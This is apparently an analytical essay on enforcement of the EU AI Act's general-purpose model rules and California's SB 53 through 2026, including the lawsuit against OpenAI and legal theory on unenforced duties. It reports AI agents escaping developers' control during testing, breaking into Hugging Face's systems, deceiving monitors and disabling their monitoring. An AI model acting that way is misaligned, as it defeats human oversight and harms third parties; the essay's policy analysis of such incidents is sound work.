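The training-data summary is a better test, because companies have little commercial reason to publish one. It helps authors and publishers find out whether a developer used their work, which may help them sue. New York employers faced a similar choice over bias audits that could be used against them in discrimination cases.

On this test, the law had a limited effect during the gap year. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major developers were slow to comply and their disclosures remained vague. Two months later, the official Bertuzzi quoted said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including in the mandatory summary. By August 2026, many developers had published only cursory information and others had published none, according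 to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

That month the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, which is the closest available count of companies that were behind. Mondaq's guide says these companies had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks, while Euractiv's account also includes companies that had done only one of the two. The exact number of missing summaries is therefore unclear, and nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many providers the Act covers. Still, the letters show that dozens of companies had not done what the Commission expected by the end of the year without enforcement powers.

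### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler gives this date, as does Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fladgate. Mondaq's guide gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wrote that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests again on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

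One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Some advanced developers did not receive these questions, because the AI Office had already been in close contact with them. In the other set, the Office asked the more than 30 companies how they complied with the copyright rules and requested the missing summaries.

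The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name them. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the requests "simple requests for information" and said that dialogue with all the companies was continuing, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. A company that ignores a request does not face an immediate fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer that one.

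Mätzler writes that the AI Office expected providers to have used the gap year to work out whether the rules covered them, draft their documents, appoint an EU representative, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply. A company that had waited for enforcement would have had to do this work while answering the regulator's questions.

### From questions to planned investigations

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself. By mid-October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

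The Commission then contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent both companies more questions on Friday 6 November, which seems to have been a second request. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the later questions covered how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed in response, and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

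ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. This is some of the better evidence that the leading developers treated the reporting duty as binding. But she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing. Even a company willing to report incidents may therefore miss some.

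On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December the Commission had announced no investigation or fine under the GPAI rules.

An investigation would have to deal with the Act's research exemption. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out during testing, and that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the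 Commission may have no case over the incidents, regardless of how a court would rule on fines for the gap year.

### Persuasion with penalties in reserve

The AI Office calls its technical talks with providers "a first tool of choice" and intends to use its formal powers when talks are not enough. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is a well-known defence of this approach. It describes enforcement as a pyramid, with advice and persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal prosecution and, at the top, loss of the firm's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the regulator should start at the bottom, move up if the firm does not cooperate, and move down again when it does.

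A regulator that starts with persuasion does not have to know in advance what kind of firm it is dealing with. A firm that misunderstood the rule will usually correct itself after a conversation, while one that was weighing its chances of being punished will stall, and the regulator can then impose tougher sanctions. Starting with punishment wastes money on firms that would have complied anyway, and can turn a well-meaning firm into an opponent. But Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion would work well only if firms believed the regulator was able and willing to escalate.

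The AI Act now has most of such a pyramid, from talks through information requests and evaluations to fines and the recall of a model. The theory therefore supports what the AI Office has done since August 2026 better than it supports the arrangement of the year before, when the office could talk to companies but could not compel them to answer questions. Providers knew that penalties were coming, which gave the talks some force. If that force was too weak, the theory would predict the larger providers' hesitation, although they may have been just as worried about copyright suits.

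The FDA's pre-notices got most recipients to submit their missing trial results. In them, the agency asked for one overdue document and warned of daily fines. During its year without enforcement powers, the AI Office held talks that covered much broader duties, and it gave no such warning.

### The case for acting early

Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident.

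Christoph similarly expects providers to conclude that the office is reluctant to confront them if its first talks end in vague assurances. His model is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Its duties for those platforms applied from August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, followed by cases against TikTok, Meta and others. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says, without giving measurements, that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

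Touzet's claim that the first months are decisive is a forecast, and her organisation wants stricter enforcement. Some evidence from other fields supports her. For example, websites restored their outside vendors within months of the GDPR taking effect. But the effect of a fine on American paper mills faded within about two years. If AI developers behave like the mills, the AI Office could recover from a slow start by imposing a penalty later, but an early penalty would not secure compliance for long.

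Advocates of stricter enforcement remain dissatisfied. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November three research and campaign groups, joined by two members of the Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

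### Seventy-two people and a trade dispute

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Its AI safety team had 38 and its regulation and compliance team had 34. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise GPAI models, according to Christoph. He also thinks the pool of independent experts who can evaluate the most advanced models is even smaller than the office's staff.

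With so few people, the office will depend partly on others to report suspected violations. Companies that build on a GPAI model can file a complaint if they suspect its provider of breaking the rules. Employees and contractors can report a provider anonymously through a secure inbox, and they are more likely to see a hidden breach than New York's job applicants were. The public also has a complaint tool, but according to Help Net Security it does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

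The office has one advantage over Europe's privacy regulators. The Commission imposes the fines itself, so it does not have to settle the kind of disputes among national authorities that slowed the GDPR cases. Companies can still challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

Political pressure could slow the office down even if it gets more staff. In July 2026 the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and Bloomberg notes that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. The Google fine shows that the Commission will sometimes penalise American companies despite the risk of retaliation. But the New York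 Times reported in September, according to Uuk's summary, that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues were still weighing the economic and geopolitical costs of regulating AI more heavily.

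## California's frontier AI law and the suit against OpenAI

Unlike the EU, California could penalise AI developers from the first day of its frontier AI law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. In November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices, but the suit's title page lists older and much broader laws. As far as public reports show, he had not asked a court for any SB 53 penalty by early December 2026.

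### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of them must:

- write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks
- publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its framework
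- report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own approach to safety and comply with it, under the provision in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. Developers can still revise the frameworks they used to publish voluntarily, but ignoring the version in force is now a breach.

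*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets the penalties. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The section does not specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many.

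A single maximum penalty would be less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows penalties of up to 3%. A developer that cared only about money would rarely delay a major release to avoid a penalty that small, even if the penalty were certain.

The state prepared to enforce the law. In November 2025, Bonta's office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

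### Which incidents developers must report

The reporting duty covers fewer events than its name suggests. A legislative analysis by the California State Assembly and a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describe four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Incident | Does it count if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them | No |
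| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Possibly, if the harm is damage to property |
| The developer loses control of a model | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

A developer generally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers, the developer would therefore not have to tell California unless someone was hurt or the model had deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

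Outsiders also cannot check whether a particular developer has reported. The Office of Emergency Services will publish annual reports from 2027, but only with anonymised and aggregated information (DLA Piper, 2025). Large developers must send the office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, but the statute makes these confidential (Counsel Stack). Members of the public can report incidents, but they would not see most serious incidents inside a laboratory.

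### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

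OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that had both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Based on tests and the judgment of its internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this autonomy.

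The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

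An unclear framework may protect OpenAI better against the charge of making false statements than against the charge of failing to carry out its safeguards. The ban on false statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but this exemption would not excuse a failure to carry out the safeguards. To decide that second charge, a court would have to work out what OpenAI's framework required. If courts interpret unclear wording in developers' favor, vague frameworks will be safer for companies than precise ones.

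OpenAI took its framework into account, since it explained in the safety report why it considered the safeguards unnecessary. But it had followed the same general practice before SB 53 existed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it.

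### What outsiders could learn from the silence

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It would have given the same answer whether it had never opened a file on GPT-5.3-Codex, had cleared OpenAI, was negotiating with the company or was preparing a lawsuit, so the answer was not evidence for any of these.

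A long period without a lawsuit is slightly more informative. Suppose that an outsider thought there was a 30% chance that the office had opened an investigation, and that one in five such investigations would become public within ten months. After ten months of silence, the chance that an investigation had begun would be:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26

The silence would lower the estimate only from 30% to about 26%. The starting numbers are invented, but the drop would be small for any office that works slowly and mostly in private. Bonta does announce some investigations, including one in January 2026 into sexual images people made with the AI model Grok. If he usually announced them, silence would be stronger evidence that he had not opened one.

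California generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, and SB 53's penalty section does not set a longer period. If the general rule applies, the state has until about February 2027 to seek a penalty over the model's release, unless the alleged breach continued. If the state does not seek one by then, OpenAI could be fairly confident that it would not pay an SB 53 penalty for the release, but it still would not have a ruling that it had complied.

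### From the Hugging Face intrusion to a lawsuit

California moved much faster after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on 30 September. He said at the time that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after its disclosure.

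Investigators had an easier starting point than in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because OpenAI had admitted the intrusion and there was an identifiable victim. They could establish that something had gone wrong without interpreting a framework, although the state must still prove that OpenAI broke the law.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, although it knew its safeguards were inadequate. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped in the weeks before the intrusion, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

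OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which cites the complaint. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

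The two sides also disagree about the investigation. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It said it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). No court has yet ruled on any of this.

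### Why general law offered more than SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither the title page nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53.

The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was also unfair competition, because California courts let plaintiffs use the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law to sue over breaches of other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is conduct that SB 53 penalises if those policies include OpenAI's published framework. However, accounts of the suit by the Associated Press, Reuters and the Los Angeles Times do not mention SB 53 or explain why Bonta chose the other laws.

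The available remedies suggest one reason:

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | None |
| Other remedies the state can seek | None in the penalty section | An order to stop the practice, return of money, surrender of profits | An order to end the nuisance |
| Who can sue | Attorney General, for penalties | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property (but not for penalties) | The state, and others in some cases |

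Bonta wants to change how OpenAI tests its models. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the suit as an effort to force new business practices on the company. An SB 53 penalty would not directly change those practices, but a judge who found unfair competition or a nuisance could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. Such an order would presumably hurt OpenAI more than a $1 million fine if the order slowed its research.

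The general laws also avoid SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the intrusion as a loss of control. The category for deceptive models might apply instead. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour, and notes that some of the company's agents disabled their monitoring. But the state would have to show that a particular deception materially increased catastrophic risk. It can argue more simply under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

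The smaller penalty could still produce a larger total, depending on how the court counts violations. The complaint names two companies, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so each violation could cost them a combined $5,000. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each company, the maximum would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted a misleading assurance as a separate violation for each of a million customers, the maximum would be $5 billion.

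A judge would be very unlikely to impose $5 billion, but California courts have counted violations in ways that produce large totals. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law. The company had marketed pelvic mesh implants deceptively, and the courts counted individual communications as violations.

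The nuisance claim is harder to predict. The state argues that unsafe testing's potential harm outweighs its social value. California courts have extended public nuisance beyond its traditional uses, for instance to hold companies liable for promoting lead paint, but a trial judge rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers in 2021.

The suit gives developers a reason to look beyond SB 53 when they assess their legal risk. A developer could correctly conclude that an incident fell below the reporting threshold and still be sued over it. A developer that publishes a framework also makes promises that prosecutors can compare with its conduct.

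### OpenAI's reply that the state singled it out

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the intrusion, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions.

Anthropic also disclosed intrusions by its own models that summer. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the AI evaluation group METR told Congress that many developers control the models they test mainly through other AI systems or written instructions. OpenAI may have had more incidents to disclose partly because it looked for them. If so, suing the company that disclosed the most could discourage others from looking.

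The reply is a weak legal defence, though. An authority has discretion to start with one company, and a competitor's breach does not excuse a defendant's own. Bonta had said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The reply may even help the state argue that the intrusion was foreseeable, since a company that knew of an industry-wide problem had reason to guard against it.

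A case against one company can also affect others. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order new safeguards, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Other developers could learn from the order or the evidence, but a settlement might keep much of the evidence private.

### Federal pressure against state AI laws

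A developer might discount SB 53 because the federal government could override it. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the proposal failed that July, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. Later that year, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation. By October 2026, Bonta's office had counted three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI and had opposed them all.

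Trump has offered companies a voluntary alternative. On 29 September 2026, the day before Bonta served his subpoena, executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an accord with Trump that committed them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The law firm WilmerHale, in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, describes this as a federal preference for self-regulation over government oversight.

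If a developer thought there was a 50% chance that Congress would block SB 53 before the state could collect a penalty, its expected penalty would fall by half. But the president cannot block the law alone. He controlled the department that enforced the TikTok law, whereas SB 53 is enforced by California's separately elected attorney general, Rob Bonta. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but it cannot repeal the law or order Bonta to ignore it.

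Even if Congress banned state laws about AI, developers might still be subject to the Unfair Competition Law, since it applies to every kind of business. Congress could also replace state rules with stricter federal ones. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members have proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models. A developer that stopped preparing for SB 53 might then have to redo much of that work for a federal regulator.

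### Moves to strengthen SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI would have had little reason to ask for this monitoring if the existing law had clearly required it, so the proposal suggests that the company saw a gap in SB 53 at the point where the Hugging Face intrusion had happened.

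The company may have had several motives. The proposal could help repair its reputation, since its own models had just caused the incident. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the added costs could also create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he accepted that more advanced models might need such protections. The current law exempts companies below the revenue threshold from its heaviest duties, so any disadvantage to smaller competitors would depend on whether California extended the new rules to them.

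Governor Gavin Newsom addressed the same gap in September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked them how to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies. The recommendations were due on 16 November, the day Bonta sued.

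California had already passed two laws that month setting standards for independent AI auditors and creating a register of them (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

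Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law in New York, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The version she agreed with legislators requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and lets the state seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so on that timetable no developer could yet have broken it.

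## Should AI developers treat unenforced safety duties as binding?

By early December 2026, the European Commission had fined nobody under its rules for general-purpose AI models, and there was no public report of a penalty under California's SB 53. A developer might take this as a reason to spend less on complying. Whether it is a good reason depends partly on what a legal duty is.

### What the bad man has to count

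In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to understand the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, one who cares nothing for ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. To him, a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does or fails to do something, and a fine is no different from a tax of the same amount. Holmes added that a statute too unpopular to enforce would be "empty words".

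On this view, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation looks like a small tax that California may never collect. But the bad man has to predict what courts will do, and a regulator's record is only part of the evidence. He also has to consider everyone who could sue him, under any law, until the time limit for suing runs out. The companies that served TikTok, for example, have to consider the next attorney general as well as the one who wrote to them.

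Other laws matter too, as OpenAI's experience shows. California sued the company under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta had given developers some warning a year earlier by saying that "all consumer protection laws apply" to them, as do antitrust and criminal laws, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). By the time he sued, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot, the Associated Press reported.

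Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. Holmes accepted that it makes sense to speak of a duty when a court will order someone to comply and imprison him if he refuses. A company cannot treat an order like that as a tax it pays to continue the same practices.

Victims may also be able to rely on an unenforced safety rule in court. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, explain that most American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety standard as negligence in itself if the standard is specific and meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A company that complies with the standard can still be found negligent. A duty to publish a safety framework may be too general to count, but a developer that skipped a specific test required by law would have a weaker defense.

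Even after counting all this, Holmes's bad man would sometimes break the rule. He has no reason to improve a report that is a little thin if nobody is likely to notice. Holmes described this attitude as a way to learn the law, not as a way to live. The legal philosopher David Luban argues in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (1997) that Holmes's rhetoric was more radical than the conclusions he meant to establish. Still, Holmes's test is useful to a developer because it corrects the mistake of considering only what the regulator might do.

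### Following a rule without a threat

H. L. A. Hart objected that theories like Holmes's leave out people who follow a rule because it is a rule, an attitude he called the internal point of view. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, explains that people who take it intend to follow the rule, criticise those who break it and regard such criticism as legitimate. They need not think the rule is morally right. They may accept it out of long-term self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do. Hart asked why legal theory should attend to the bad man and ignore the "puzzled man", who will do what the law requires if someone tells him what it is.

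In late 2025, before SB 53 took effect, some developers looked like the puzzled man, who wants to know what the law requires so that he can obey it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that they were asking how to comply without revealing trade secrets. They were also working out which policies to disclose and which later changes to report, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Puzzle Over California AI Safety Rules* (2025). They were therefore taking the law into account before anyone could be penalised under it. But a well-advised bad man, who cares only about penalties, would have asked the same questions, and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Bloomberg Law that the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". Developers' attitude to the law will be easier to judge when a duty conflicts with something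 they want to do, such as releasing a model before a rival.

Hart described the internal point of view but did not show that a company ought to adopt it. He thought a legal system could exist only if its officials accepted the law, but ordinary people could obey purely to avoid penalties. In *Rules, Standards, and the Internal Point of View*, the legal scholar Dale Nance (2006) argues that wider acceptance is desirable because it saves enforcement costs and brings a society closer to governing itself. The saving would be considerable in AI, where the EU's AI Office has 72 people in its safety and compliance teams. But the public gets most of these benefits, so they will persuade only a developer that cares about the public or expects harsher laws if voluntary compliance fails.

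### What directors may not do knowingly

Company law gives directors a reason to comply with rules, whatever they think of them. The leading statement of this principle comes from a coal mining case in Delaware, where OpenAI and many other American companies are incorporated.

In April 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Two years earlier, the company had pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that killed two others. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had publicly called it silly to think that regulators knew more about mine safety than he did. When Massey's rival Alpha agreed to buy it, shareholders asked a Delaware court to block the merger because their claims against Massey's directors would pass to Alpha.

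The judge, Leo Strine (2011), refused to block Massey's merger in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, but he thought the claims against the directors were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Delaware allows corporations to pursue only "lawful business" by "lawful acts". A director who knowingly makes a company break the law for profit is therefore disloyal to the company, even if the company makes money from it. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," Strine wrote. Directors who dislike a law can lobby against it, but they must try in good faith to comply until it changes.

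This reasoning rules out using the expected-penalty model to decide whether to obey. A board may compare the costs of different ways to comply with SB 53, but it may not decide to skip a duty because the fine is small and unlikely.

Strine's argument makes no exception for trivial rules, such as a parking restriction that a delivery company's drivers ignore, though he did not need to decide that question. A small breach is still unlawful, but a shareholder would struggle to show that it had cost the company much. The argument also covers long-ignored rules, except in the few places where a law can lapse through long disuse (desuetude). Strine criticises the law professor Melvin Eisenberg for arguing that a director can consciously cause a company to act illegally and still be loyal to it. This dispute matters little for frontier safety duties, which are recent and concern severe risks.

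The duty is hard to enforce. Shareholders must prove that directors knew they were failing in their duties, and directors who try in good faith to comply but fail are not liable. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* because the shareholders had lost the right to pursue them when they lost their Massey shares in the merger. No trial decided whether the directors had broken their duty.

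A director who thought like Holmes's bad man might discount the duty for that reason, but would risk more personally than with an ordinary business mistake. Massey's charter protected its directors from paying damages even for gross negligence, but Delaware law does not let a charter protect directors who knowingly break the law. Strine noted that insurance might not cover knowing violations either.

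OpenAI's main business is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. It is still a corporation, so Strine's requirement that corporations act lawfully should apply to it. Its directors might argue that breaking a rule serves the mission, for instance by keeping a careful developer ahead of reckless ones. Strine wrote about companies that broke the law for profit, but the requirement covers other motives too.

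The mission can also give more officials a reason to intervene. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit behind OpenAI, wrote that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that requirement (WTOP News, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, 2025). Unlike Massey's shareholders, the attorneys general can act without owning stock.

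### Harm too large to pay for

A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to be careful even without a regulator. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) examines when this is enough. Liability works less well if the company could not pay for all the harm or might never be sued, while regulation works less well if the regulator knows less about the risk than the company does. The choice between them also depends on administrative costs.

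Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the problem in mathematical form. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident would do. Society wants the company to choose the x that minimises

x + p(x) × h

The company instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that victims sue after an accident, h is the harm, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the last two. The company spends too little on care if q is below 1 or if the harm exceeds its assets.

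Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and could cause a $500 billion catastrophe. A precaution costing $200 million would reduce the probability of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so society would want the developer to take it. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so the precaution saves it at most $50 million in expected payments. The developer would be at least $150 million better off without the precaution, even if victims were certain to sue.

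A regulator can solve this by requiring the precaution in advance. Shavell generally favours using regulation and liability together, but the larger the harm compared with the company's assets, the less liability adds. California has relied more on duties that apply before any harm occurs. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), SB 53 creates no new liability for harm and focuses on transparency and risk management, whereas the earlier bill that legislators negotiated down to SB 53 would have made developers liable for catastrophic risks.

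Shavell assumes in his model that companies must meet the regulator's standard to operate. If nobody enforces the standard and companies ignore it, the public gets neither the precaution nor adequate compensation.

Early non-enforcement is therefore a worse guide in frontier AI than in most fields. If breaking a duty created a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, a developer could break it for ten years and still have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, so an uneventful decade would be little evidence of whether the duty was needed. The regulator could also suddenly start enforcing the duty after an accident, when compliance would come too late for the victims. California sued OpenAI soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, although nobody was reported hurt.

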